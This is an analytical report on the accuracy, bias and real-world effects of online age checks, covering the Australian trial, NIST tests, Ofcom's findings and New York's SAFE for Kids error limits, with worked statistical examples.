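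The test is lenient, and mean absolute error is the wrong measure because it doesn't distinguish estimates that are too high from estimates that are too low. If a program estimated everyone in one ethnic group as two years too old and everyone in another as two years too young, the test would find no difference between the groups, even though the program would let in minors from the first and refuse adults from the second. Comparing false acceptances and false rejections would expose the problem, and the Age Check Certification Scheme acknowledges that looking at these rates by skin tone would strengthen its assessment.

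Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian reanalysed the trial's data by ethnic background and found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The software was more likely to wrongly class young people from these groups as over the age limit and older people as under it. The trial had released the raw data on ethnic background but had not published accuracy rates for each group.

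The newspaper also noted that the published analysis by skin tone used only automated tests. Those 23,040 tests make up 81% of the larger total for the whole trial, so most of the trial's data seems to have come from automated testing. But the Age Check Certification Scheme says most samples in its performance results came from school testing.

The trial's main report says that the testers found "no substantial difference in the outcomes" for Indigenous Australians. The part on estimation is more cautious, noting that the samples for such groups were too small and that more testing is needed. Because a small sample can miss a real difference, the main report claimed more than the evidence supported even before the Guardian's analysis.

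Tony Allen, the trial's director, told Biometric Update that his team had helped the journalists understand the data and had not reported everything it could show. He welcomed the analysis and said the team had released the data partly to encourage such work. A spokesperson for eSafety said all such tools need continued retraining, especially for ages 13 to 15 and for Australia's range of ethnic groups. Neither disputed the Guardian's findings in these comments.

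The trial also drew criticism from a board member, who resigned in protest, and from a lobby group representing companies such as Meta and Google. Those companies have an interest in the outcome because they have to apply the checks. The tester is also connected to the industry, because it certifies age-checking products, and its report lists its own certification scheme among the ways vendors had validated their software. eSafety's spokesperson described the trial as independent. The testers released data that outsiders could use to challenge their conclusions, which is the strongest evidence of good faith.

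### NIST's continuing tests

NIST tests only the estimation software, not the rest of the age check. Companies submit their programs, and NIST runs them on large sets of photographs, including some from immigration applications, border crossings and police records. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Grother and colleagues, May 2024) was the first report in the series.

The early results are now mainly a baseline. In October 2024, the leading program, from Idemia, had a mean absolute error of about 2.75 years on application and border photographs, averaged across both sexes and 13 ages, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Yoti's program did better for 13- to 16-year-olds, with an average error of 1.88 years. But Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* also reports a true positive rate of only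 57% for that group and a false positive rate of 8.3% for children aged 8 to 12.

Biometric Update reported that by January 2026 a Yoti program had reached a mean absolute error of 1.71 years in one category, white men aged 18 to 30 in police photographs that showed the face at fairly high resolution. Yoti argues that these are the closest images in NIST's collection to phone selfies. The photographs include no minors, so the result does not show how many children the program would let in.

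NIST's Challenge 25 test measures that directly by counting how often a program estimates that someone under 18 is 25 or older. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Dermalog had the lowest rate in the 15 May 2026 update, at 0.017, plus or minus 0.010. At that rate, about 17 of every 1,000 minors would pass, or between 7 and 27 allowing for the margin. Even with a seven-year buffer, the best program accepted some minors on ordinary photographs. The buffer also means that most adults under 25 would have to prove their age in another way.

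The May results also improved for some groups whose ages earlier programs had estimated less accurately. Innovatrics reduced its mean absolute error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. That is still about twice Yoti's figure for young white men, but the two figures come from different programs and photographs, so they cannot show how much of the gap is due to ethnicity.

No single age estimation program is best for every use. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) explains that the rankings change with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the pass mark. A pornography site that uses Challenge 25 needs a program that almost never estimates a 17-year-old to be 25 or older. It is much harder to tell a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old, as a social network with a minimum age of 16 must do. A vendor that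 advertises first place in a NIST table may have earned it in a category that has little to do with the buyer's age limit.

### Ofcom's assessment of checks at 16

Ofcom, Britain's regulator, had to judge whether these methods were good enough for the new social media limit. In June, Griffiths (2026) wrote to the government on Ofcom's behalf that checks at 16 should be technically feasible.

Ofcom's October assessment concluded that the four accepted methods, including facial age estimation, are "currently capable of being highly effective" (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*). Each platform still has to make sure that its own version works.

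In the Australian tests, six products accepted 73% of 15-year-olds when no challenge age was set. A British platform could reduce this figure by setting the pass mark at 19, but most 16- and 17-year-olds would then fall below it and need the fallback.

Many of the teenagers closest to the age limit will have to fall back on photo ID. The VPNLab article *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* puts the number of 16- and 17-year-olds with neither a passport nor a driving licence at 150,000. A high challenge age therefore deprives the teenagers closest to the limit of an advantage of facial estimation, which is that it works without documents.

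According to Jackson, platforms could also offer adults the three methods that Ofcom accepts only for proving that someone is 18. Some existing users may not need a new check if the platform already has reliable information showing that they are old enough.

### What laboratory tests leave out

A laboratory error rate for facial estimation covers only the first step of a check that has a fallback. Suppose 100 17-year-olds apply for social media accounts, and a face scan with a challenge age accepts 20 of them. The other 80 have to show photo ID. If 94% of them have it, about five still can't get an account, even if the document check makes no mistakes. Others may give up because they don't want to send a passport to a company they have never heard of. A test of the face scan alone would count all 80 as failures, though most could still get an account. It also would not show who gave up.

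The fallback can also let in children whom the face scan stopped, such as a 15-year-old who uses an older brother's driving licence. To find the error rate of the whole process, a tester would have to follow the same people from the face scan to the final decision.

Real users also take worse pictures than people in a controlled test, for example on old phones in dark bedrooms. The Age Check Certification Scheme found that accuracy varied in poor conditions. NIST has begun to study such effects with video, and in slides from 2025 it describes a new dataset of 482 people filmed from the front and a smaller set of 29 people with their heads turned. Tests with mystery shoppers come closer to everyday use and can show whether a product is convenient. In the Australian trial, 80% of Yoti's test users were satisfied or very satisfied, but volunteers in a trial have little reason to lie about their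 age.

A child who wants an account may try several times, and some products invite a retry when the result is uncertain. If a 14-year-old had a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The true figure would probably be lower, because software that correctly judges a face as young once is likely to do so again. But a different angle or stronger light could change the estimate, and a test that allows only one attempt per person cannot measure how much retrying helps.

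The Australian testers did try some forms of cheating. Luciditi's product, for example, passed tests that used fake images and recorded selfies. But liveness detection cannot stop a child who asks an adult to look into the camera. If the software correctly estimates that the helper is 22, the check lets the child in, and a laboratory would count no error.

Ofcom acknowledges that "no age assurance method is completely robust against circumvention by children", as Jackson reports. It plans to monitor how children get round the new limit, including with virtual private networks, and to publish its findings within twelve months of the ban starting. If it starts on 26 May 2027 as planned, the findings will be due by late May 2028.

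## Numerical accuracy limits and who bears the errors

Ofcom decided against numerical thresholds for age checks, but New York has set a maximum error rate for minors of every age. On 28 July 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, released final rules under the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, a 2024 law on social media. (A separate New York law covers chatbots.)

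According to the law firm ZwillGen's guide, *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a platform may show New Yorkers a feed personalised from their past behaviour only if it has established that they are adults or a parent has consented. It also needs a parent's consent to send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. Minors without consent keep their accounts and can still see, for example, posts from people they follow in date order. An adult who fails the check therefore loses the personalised feed but keeps the account, a milder result than under the British and Australian account limits.

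The rules take effect on 25 January 2027 unless a court blocks them. NetChoice, a technology trade association, has asked a federal judge to do so, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com.

### The limits for each age

Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* quotes the highest false acceptance rates that a method may have:

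| Age of the minor | Highest permitted false acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 and 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

The rates leave out users who refuse to provide the data requested and cases where the method gives no answer.

Separate limits for each age stop a company from hiding poor results for teenagers behind good results for small children. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users of each age from 8 to 17, and its age check performs exactly at the limit for every group. It would wrongly accept 330 of the 10,000 minors, or 3.3%, and 230 of those would be 16 or 17.

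The limits loosen towards 18 because ages close to 18 are harder to judge and a strict limit would turn away many young adults. Andy Lulham, chief operating officer of Verifymy, which sells age checks based on email addresses, told Biometric Update that the higher limits for 16- and 17-year-olds were "pragmatic" because they reduce friction for adults. Mistakes about older teenagers also probably do less harm, since a 17-year-old who gets the adult feed would be entitled to it within a year, while a 9-year-old would have it nine years early.

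The limits are the same as in the attorney general's September 2025 proposal, as quoted in Biometric Update's *New York's proposed age assurance rules 'clearest and smartest' to emerge*. In the Knight-Georgetown Institute's comments on that proposal, *New York Office of the Attorney General's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE)*, Rescorla and Cooper (2025) asked for a limit on false rejections and a different approach to circumvention. The attorney general adopted neither. On parental consent, the proposal did not automatically accept methods approved under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, but ZwillGen reports that the final rules treat COPPA's consent requirements as sufficient in some circumstances.

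### What the limit at 17 costs young adults

The effect of the 15% limit can be worked out for an imaginary facial age estimation program, under these assumptions:

- The program's errors follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age.
- Its mean absolute error is 1.3 years at every age, the best figure in the Australian trial.
- Everyone takes the check once and does not cheat.
- A person aged exactly 17.5 represents all 17-year-olds.

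If the errors follow a bell curve, dividing the mean absolute error by 0.798 gives the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the errors are spread. Here it is 1.3 ÷ 0.798, or about 1.63 years.

With the cut-off at 18, a person aged 17.5 passes if the program overestimates their age by at least half a year, or about 0.31 standard deviations. This happens 38% of the time, well over the 15% limit. To meet the limit, the cut-off has to be 1.04 standard deviations above 17.5, because only 15% of errors are higher than that. This gives 17.5 + (1.04 × 1.63), or about 19.2.

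The table compares three cut-offs. The highest, 21.3, is what the program would need if the 1% limit for ages 8 to 13 also applied at 17.

| True age | Type of mistake | Cut-off 18 | Cut-off 19.2 | Cut-off 21.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 | Accepted | 18% | 5% | under 1% |
| 17.5 | Accepted | 38% | 15% | 1% |
| 18.5 | Rejected | 38% | 66% | 96% |
| 20.5 | Rejected | 6% | 21% | 69% |
| 21.5 | Rejected | 2% | 8% | 45% |

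Even the looser limit turns away many of the youngest adults. Raising the cut-off from 18 to 19.2 keeps out 23 more of every 100 people aged 17.5, but also turns away 28 more of every 100 aged 18.5. A 1% limit would turn away almost everyone aged 18.5 and nearly half of those aged 21.5.

Results for a real product look worse for adults than the imaginary program's. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) cites the Australian trial's test of Yoti's software, which accepted 25% of 17-year-olds with the cut-off at 18. That is lower than the imaginary program's 38%, but the software also rejected 53% of 18-year-olds and 50% of 19-year-olds, so it seems to have underestimated ages in this range. To get from 25% down to New York's 15%, Yoti's customers would have to raise the cut-off and reject more young adults.

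Measured error rates are also unreliable when the sample is small. In the Australian trial, Needemand's hand-movement check had a false acceptance rate of 14.29% for 17-year-olds, just within New York's limit. But the testers tried it on only seven 17-year-olds and it accepted one, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. To be 95% confident that a method meets the 0.1% limit for children aged 7 or under, a tester would need to try it on about 3,000 of them without a single false acceptance.

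The 2025 proposal required a sample large enough for "reliable and statistically significant results", based on the population of New York State. Rescorla and Cooper objected that statistical significance applies to testing hypotheses, not to measuring a rate, and that a sample's precision depends on its own size and hardly at all on the state's population. They recommended that the rules specify a margin of error and a confidence level instead.

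### No limit on turning adults away

Testers must measure false rejections when they certify a method each year, and platforms must let users appeal, but the rules set no maximum false rejection rate. The hypothetical program would comply with a cut-off of either 19.2 or 21.3, although the higher one rejects 96% of people aged 18.5. A cautious platform can therefore protect itself against penalties by choosing a higher cut-off, which wrongly rejects more young adults.

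In the notice accompanying the proposal, the attorney general's office argued that a limit was unnecessary because platforms already want as many users as possible to prove that they are adults. This argument is reasonable for a large social network, which earns more when people scroll through a personalised feed. The office estimated that a check costs about five cents at scale, according to Rescorla and colleagues, so offering rejected adults a second method would often pay for itself.

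Rescorla and Cooper replied that platforms also have to weigh the expense and complexity of running several methods and guiding users through them. Platforms have the least incentive to accommodate small groups of adults who are difficult to check. A platform can exclude the 1% of adults with neither a passport nor much online history without noticeably changing its revenue, but those adults lose the feature entirely.

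Every common method fails some young adults. Rescorla and Cooper cite Verifymy's own figures for its email-based check, which failed to confirm 11% of men and 18% of women aged 18 to 24. They also cite a 2020 survey in which 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 had no valid government photo ID. These people may simply lack the records that the method relies on.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, a commentary on New York's final rules, argues that limiting only false acceptances encourages platforms to choose methods that are more likely to turn adults away. The argument is weaker for New York's law than for others, because a rejected adult there can still use the platform. Having no limit on false rejections would do more harm where failing the check means losing an account.

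### When no method gives an answer

Some checks end without a result. An email address may be too new to reveal anything about its owner, or a camera may not capture a usable image. Under the final rules, a platform may presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other actual knowledge that the user is a minor.

The presumption helps adults who have no documents and little online history. It also gives the personalised feed to minors whom the methods cannot classify. Platforms benefit in both cases, so without another rule they would have a reason to prefer methods that often fail to classify users.

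The 2025 proposal addressed this with a second limit, the "total accuracy minimum", which at least one of a platform's methods must meet. That method's combined rate of false acceptances and inconclusive results may not exceed the rates in the table of limits. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that certification under the final rules still tests for both minimums. If the numbers are unchanged, the presumption can cover at most 15% of 17-year-olds and 1% of children aged 8 to 13, because it applies only when every method is inconclusive, including the one that meets this limit.

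A child can't get the presumption just by refusing to take a selfie, because the proposal defined an inconclusive result as one that follows "receipt of all requested information". The proposal was less clear about near misses. If the cut-off were 19.2 and the software estimated someone's age as 18.6, the proposal's examples suggested that the platform should treat that person as a minor. Rescorla and Cooper wanted the result to count as inconclusive, so that the platform would offer the person another method.

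On a platform that offers only the face check, their change and the presumption could together cancel the effect of the buffer. In the worked example, 23% of people aged 17.5 have an estimated age between 18 and 19.2. If those results counted as inconclusive, the platform could presume that all of these people were adults. Together with the 15% who pass outright, 38% would get the adult feed, the same share as with no buffer. The total accuracy minimum would prohibit this, but Rescorla and Cooper also proposed deleting that minimum.

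### The 98% requirement

Each method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to deceive it, such as holding a photograph of an adult up to the camera. Under the proposal, testers would follow a recognised standard or, if none existed, try various attacks weighted towards the most common risks.

The test's result depends heavily on which attacks the tester tries. Suppose a program detects every printed photograph but only half of deepfake videos. A tester who tries 96 photographs and 4 deepfakes records 98 detections out of 100, so the program passes. If the tester tries 50 of each, the same program detects 75 and fails.

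The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that a detection rate makes sense only for a specific set of attack techniques. Weighting the techniques by how common they are doesn't fully solve the problem, because a platform often doesn't know about the attempts that succeeded. The mix of techniques also changes as children discover new ones.

Minors can sometimes avoid the age check entirely. For example, a teenager in Buffalo can use a virtual private network (VPN) to make their device appear to be outside New York. Rescorla and Cooper noted that the attorney general's notice focused on biometric attacks, although a cumulative 98% requirement could also be read to cover VPNs. In that case, platforms might have to collect users' precise locations or allow only certain devices. Adults would then give up privacy or lose access because some minors use VPNs.

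A detection rate also doesn't count honest users whom the software mistakes for cheats. A program that flagged every blurred selfie would catch many fakes, but it would also flag people whose old phones take blurry photos. Platforms must record how many users they deny adult status because of circumvention, but there is no limit on false rejections, which include adults wrongly accused of circumvention.

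Rescorla and Cooper would replace the 98% figure with a duty to take appropriate steps against the most common risks, similar to Ofcom's approach. This would avoid a misleading number but bring back the vagueness that vendors complained about in Britain. The attorney general could instead keep a numerical limit, publish a standard set of attacks, and update the set every year. Products' scores would then be comparable, though vendors might prepare for the published attacks and neglect others.

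### Methods that pass separately and fail together

A platform that offers several methods can meet New York's limit for each one and still admit a much larger share of minors than that limit allows. Suppose it offers a face check and an email check, each of which accepts 15% of 17-year-olds, the most New York allows, and anyone who fails one can try the other. If the two methods' errors are independent, about 72% of 17-year-olds (0.85 × 0.85) would fail both. The other 28% could get in, nearly twice the limit for a single method.

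Rescorla and colleagues warn that this multiplication is unreliable because the mistakes may be related. The combined rate stays at 15% if exactly the same 17-year-olds pass both checks, and rises to 30% if none would pass both. The separate test results are the same in all these cases, so a tester has to put the same people through both methods to find out which case applies.

For adults, a second method has the opposite effect. The imaginary face check with its cut-off at 19.2 rejects 66% of people aged 18.5. If the platform then accepts photo ID, and 15% of them have none, the share who fail both is 0.66 × 0.15, or about 10%, again assuming independence. The share could be as high as 15% if the people without ID also look young. Rescorla and colleagues give the example of people who cover their faces for religious reasons, who may be unable to use either method.

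A document check can therefore let through many adults who failed the first check while admitting few additional minors, as long as minors don't borrow someone else's ID. A second age estimate with an error rate near its own 15% limit also lets adults through but admits many more minors. New York's rules generally don't require platforms to offer a choice of methods, but platforms that use government ID must usually provide an alternative.

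In a 2025 Knight-Georgetown Institute proposal, Rescorla and Cooper called for a "collective maximum failure rate", a limit on the share of users who cannot prove their age by any of the methods a platform offers. They kept New York's false acceptance limits for each method but proposed none for the combination. A platform could therefore have met the collective limit by adding more methods, each of which would have given minors another chance to pass as adults. In the institute's July 2026 proposal, Winecoff and Cooper recommended limits on both kinds of error across the whole system, based on what happens to users in practice.

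Nobody yet knows what the limit on false rejections should be. Rescorla and Cooper left the percentage blank, explaining that too few services had used age checks for long enough to provide the evidence.

Whole-system tests would also cost more. A vendor can have one face check certified and sell it to many platforms, but each platform may combine it with different methods, in a different order and with different retry rules. NetChoice's *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* objects that annual accuracy tests burden smaller services most. NetChoice speaks for companies that would have to pay for the tests, and it points out that the vendors and certifiers who praised the rules will profit from them. Still, a small platform would pay more per user, because the cost of testing a complete system does not fall in proportion to the number of users.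 Winecoff and Cooper suggest limiting age-check duties to services that are large or especially risky for children.

Errors in actual use are also hard to measure, because a platform cannot tell whether someone who abandoned the age check was a minor or an adult. An auditor could have volunteers of known ages go through the platform's real process, but they may be more patient than ordinary users.

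Limits on both false acceptances and false rejections would also rule out facial estimation near the age threshold if they applied to each method separately. Suppose a law allowed a method to accept up to 15% of people aged 17.5 and reject up to 15% of those aged 18.5. Under the worked example's assumptions, the software would need a mean absolute error of about 0.39 years, less than a third of the best figure in the Australian trial. If the limit on false rejections applied to the whole system instead, a platform could keep using today's software as long as it gave rejected adults a more precise way to prove their age.

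## What happened once age checks were in force

An age check law can succeed at one stage and fail at the next, so each stage needs its own evidence. Services may install checks that minors pass easily. Minors blocked from one site may open another. Even if fewer minors reach the services a law covers, minors overall may see as much harmful material as before.

Britain has the fullest record so far. In July 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, published the report on age checks that the Online Safety Act requires. Most of its data come from the first six months after the Act's child protection duties began on 25 July 2025. Ofcom used its legal powers to demand information from 32 services: 19 for pornography, nine for social media and four for dating. It also used surveys, software that recorded children's browsing, and commercial estimates of web traffic. The 32 services are not a representative sample,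 and Ofcom warns that it did not aim to establish whether age checks caused the changes it found.

### Which services installed checks

The 32 services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, compared with 3 million in the previous six months. The law is the obvious cause, since most of these services introduced their checks on or around the day the duties began. The monthly number peaked in August and then declined, probably because services did not recheck users who had already passed. The total counts checks, not people, and excludes age inference, which may estimate every user's age repeatedly.

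On average, 57.8% of users who completed a check were judged to be adults, or older than the service's challenge age. The rest were not all children, because a 20-year-old whose age the software estimates correctly still fails a check with a challenge age of 21. The data do not show how many of these adults later passed a second check.

By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks, up from 41 the previous August. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 showed pornography to anyone. The ten most popular sites all had checks.

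These counts overstate how common age checks are across the market as a whole. According to Ofcom, the top 100 sites receive just over 20% of British visitors to adult sites, so most visitors go to sites outside the count. When Ofcom grouped the top 200 by their earlier traffic, it found checks on about 90% of the busier sites but no more than 25% of the quieter ones. The number of top-100 sites with checks has also fallen steadily since January 2026. This can happen without any site removing its checks, when sites without checks gain visitors and push sites with checks out of the ranking.

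Some services also installed weak checks. Just under two-thirds of the services that used facial age estimation set a challenge age, most often 21. Five of the social media services asked for an age check only when a user tried to open adult content or features, and four of those five used facial estimation without a challenge age. The Australian trial found that software set up this way accepts many teenagers just below the age limit.

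### Children at sites with checks

Children may not answer survey questions about pornography truthfully, so Ofcom's best evidence comes from tracking. It recruited 701 children aged 8 to 14 and recorded the sites and apps they opened on their phones, tablets and computers for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these children, 8% visited a pornography service, and half of those children visited only services with age checks.

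Most visits were short, with 65% lasting less than ten seconds and another 22% less than thirty. Any stay of at least one second counted as a visit, even if the child saw only a request for proof of age. The software did not record what was on the screen. Ofcom takes the short visits as a sign that many children left when they reached an age check. That is plausible, though a child who opens a site by accident also leaves quickly.

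Five children visited pornography services both in this study and in an earlier one conducted before the duties began. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to eight. The checks are the most likely reason for the drop, but five children are too few to represent the country, and Pornhub also stopped accepting new British registrations in February 2026, during the study.

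The position of the check also seems to matter. Some sites show a blank page until the visitor passes the check. Others first show a gallery of pictures, often of clothed people in suggestive poses, and ask for proof of age when the visitor clicks on one. Children stayed significantly longer on the galleries than on the blank pages. Because the children chose which sites to open, other differences between the sites could explain part of this gap.

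Checks on dating apps seem to have achieved less. An Ipsos panel that tracks people's devices found that 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in May 2025, and 12% did in December, when the apps had age checks. Visitors of that age averaged one to four hours on each app that month, so some had probably got past the check.

The panel included only 193 teenagers of this age in May and 118 in December. If these were simple random samples, the true share could have risen or fallen by about seven percentage points. The matching figures therefore can't show that the checks had no effect, but they do suggest that the checks were not reliably keeping older teenagers out. All four dating services in Ofcom's sample used facial estimation, some without a challenge age and two without liveness detection. The services have since begun to add both.

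Among users who had completed a check, the same services later identified fewer than 0.04% as minors. Either very few minors got in, or the services rarely found the ones who did. The Ipsos data make the second explanation more likely.

### Where visitors went instead

The tracked children visited 257 pornography services, and 121 of those services (47%) had no age check. Only 4% of the panel, about 28 children, reached a service with openly accessible pornography. One 14-year-old boy, who had visited only Pornhub in the earlier study, visited 25 pornography services in the later one.

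Search engines help children find these sites. Of the children who visited pornography services, 62% went to one directly from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom ran general pornography searches on Google in May 2026 without logging in, a third of first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. The share was 54% in a similar exercise on Bing in June, but the two figures are not comparable because the methods differed.

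Traffic data show a similar pattern among users of all ages. Ofcom compared 58 pornography services using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. Daily visitors fell sharply at the services that introduced checks in July 2025 but stayed broadly stable across the group of 17 that never did. Ten of those 17 gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

This comparison is the strongest British evidence that age checks drive people away from the sites that use them. The season and the news were the same for both groups of sites, but only the sites with new checks suddenly lost visitors. The comparison cannot show how many of those visitors were children, because Similarweb does not separate visitors by age, and many adults also refuse to prove their age to a pornography site.

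Migration to unchecked sites does not account for all the missing visitors. If everyone had moved to those sites, total visitors across adult services would have stayed level, but estimated daily visitors across about 21,000 services fell by roughly a third. Some people may have stopped watching. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they had cut down. Others may still be watching without being counted, because the data exclude people who were already connected to a VPN when they opened a site. The total also counts a person once for each site visited in a day, so someone who used to visit three sites and now visits one lowers it by two, despite still watching.

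Because some American states passed age-check laws and others did not, researchers can more easily separate the effect of a law from a national trend. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2023) used a synthetic control, which compares a state that has a law with a weighted mix of states without one, chosen because the mix behaved similarly before the law began. A British academic association told Ofcom that, according to this research, the laws may have reduced searches for sites that complied but strengthened the market position of sites that did not.

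Searches are an indirect measure of visits, since people can also type in an address or use a bookmark. *Are You 18?* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) examined visits to the sites themselves. Ofcom reports that both this study and *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) found users shifting from services with age checks to services without them. These American results make it less likely that the British pattern was a coincidence of timing. But as Ofcom summarises them, they concern users in general, so they do not show how many minors moved.

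### Whether children saw less harmful material

Ofcom surveyed about 1,400 children aged 11 to 17 in March and April 2025, before the duties began, and about 1,600 in November and December, after they began. It showed them a list of kinds of harmful content and asked which they remembered seeing online in the past four weeks. 70% of children remembered seeing at least one kind before the duties began, and 73% did afterwards. Sampling error could produce a three-point difference, so the survey found no measurable change.

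However, the question is a crude measure of exposure. A girl who saw forty posts about self-harm in one month and two in another would count as exposed both times. The list also includes bullying, hateful posts and dangerous challenges, which the Act does not require services to keep behind an age check, so the total could hide a large fall in exposure to pornography alone.

The share of children who said they had come across something inappropriate that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable did fall, from 29% to 24%. In another survey, of 8- to 17-year-olds with social media profiles, 16% said they had seen less upsetting or inappropriate material since July 2025, and 11% said they could no longer use something they had used before.

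None of these figures can show what effect the law had, because Ofcom had no comparable group of children whom the duties did not cover. If harmful content was already spreading, the duties may have helped even where the figures stayed flat. But the results do not support the claim that age checks have made children's online lives much safer overall.

Poor moderation may partly explain the lack of change, because an age check helps only if the service also recognises harmful posts and keeps them out of children's feeds. Children told Ofcom that they most often came across harmful content through recommendation systems.

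### Inferring age from behaviour

Four of the nine social media services relied first on behavioural age inference. A new user types in a date of birth. A statistical model then uses signals from the account, such as the user's activity and profile contents, to predict whether the user is a child or an adult. The prediction can change as the user's activity continues. If the prediction is uncertain, or if the user tries to open adult content or change the age on the account, the service may ask for a selfie, a document or a credit card.

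An age inference model needs behaviour to analyse, so it can't assess a new user. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), a summary on its website, rules out inference for enforcing the planned under-16 account limit for this reason. By the time the model identifies a 13-year-old, the child has already used an account.

A service that admits children but restricts what they see can get round the delay by treating every new user as a child until the model has enough evidence that the user is an adult. Ofcom expects services to do this, even for users who have declared themselves over 18. New adult users therefore get a restricted service at first or have to take another check.

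To find out how well the models worked, Ofcom asked each of the four services how many users received its child protections. It compared these figures with its own estimates, based on several sources, of how many children used each service. In some cases the service's figure was consistently lower, which suggests the model may have missed a significant proportion of children.

Part of the gap may arise because Ofcom's estimates include people who use a service without logging in, whereas the services mostly counted accounts. Ofcom also withheld the services' names and figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the gaps were. Even matching totals would not prove that a model works, because a service that mistook 100,000 children for adults and 100,000 adults for children would still report the right number of children.

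The services defended inference on privacy grounds, saying that asking everyone for identity documents would mean collecting sensitive data from large numbers of young people, while inference mostly uses information the services already hold. Inference can spare teenagers from having to upload a passport, but the model has to keep analysing what people do, including adults who would have needed only one check. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts inference as a way to find under-13s who have got past a strong age check, but not as a replacement for a weak or missing one.

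### Australia: fewer accounts, much the same use

Australia's law limits accounts, so its most direct result is a fall in the share of children who have them. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports the regulator's latest figures. In November and December 2025, 52.4% of 10- to 15-year-olds surveyed had an account on at least one restricted platform. In March and April 2026, 42.1% of the 803 children surveyed had one, but 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks.

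Both results can be true because children can watch some public videos without logging in, or use another person's account. The fall in accounts was statistically significant on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most of the children used social media as often as before, and that their parents now knew less about it. The regulator blamed platforms for failing to introduce effective checks.

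The ban probably caused much of the fall in accounts, since it required platforms to close them and the fall came within months. But a before-and-after survey cannot rule out other explanations, such as children being less willing to admit to having an account once the ban began. Social media companies urged caution about the early data (iTnews, *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data*, August 2026), though they had an obvious interest in doing so because tougher powers and penalties were under discussion.

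An earlier eSafety report, from March 2026, found that between 63% and 69% of under-16s had kept their accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. These figures come from a survey of parents and presumably cover only children who already had an account, which would explain why they are higher than 42.1%.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the law's effect in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, a study in the medical journal BMJ. They recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the ban and questioned 408 of them again about three months after it began. They used regression discontinuity, a method that relies on people just under 16 being similar to people just over it. If the law works, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday.

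The result was almost uninformative. The analysis of daily use included only 49 people just below the threshold and 38 just above it. The estimated jump was about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The result was therefore consistent with the law having ended nearly all daily use among 15-year-olds or none of it. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of 45 points, so they were likely to miss a modest effect.

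The comparison is also imprecise near the age cutoff, because Barnes and colleagues grouped participants by their age at the follow-up. Someone who turned 16 in February counted as unaffected, despite having spent two months under the ban and perhaps having lost an account.

The simple percentages are more suggestive. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, and hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds. This may be an early effect of the ban, but it may also reflect ordinary changes as teenagers grow older, because the groups differed from the start.

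More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. The check they most often remembered was a request to state their age. In a commentary on the study, quoted by Psychiatric News, the researcher Amrit Kaur Purba wrote that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". The evidence mostly concerns a ban with weak checks, so it cannot show what strong checks would have done.

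*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) gives a more definite estimate of compliance, based on a survey of 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of the 16- to 18-year-olds, whom the ban does not cover. If the younger group would otherwise have matched the older one, the share who complied is 1 − (63.8 ÷ 87.1), or about 27%.

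That assumption matters because the survey has no data from before the ban. Platform use rises with age among the older teenagers, from 81% at 16 to 91% at 18. If 14- and 15-year-olds would normally resemble 16-year-olds, the compliance estimate drops to about 21%. If they would resemble Americans of their own age, 97.5% of whom used the platforms, it rises to 35%. The American survey supports the view that the ban reduced use, because use there is roughly level from 14 to 18, while in Australia it is lower at the banned ages. But the two countries may differ for other reasons.

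The three surveys measured continued use in different ways:

| Survey | Ages | Period | Used a restricted platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, reported by EconoTimes | 10 to 15 | Past four weeks | 81.5% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 12 to 15 | Past week | Over 85% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 14 and 15 | Past week | 63.8% |

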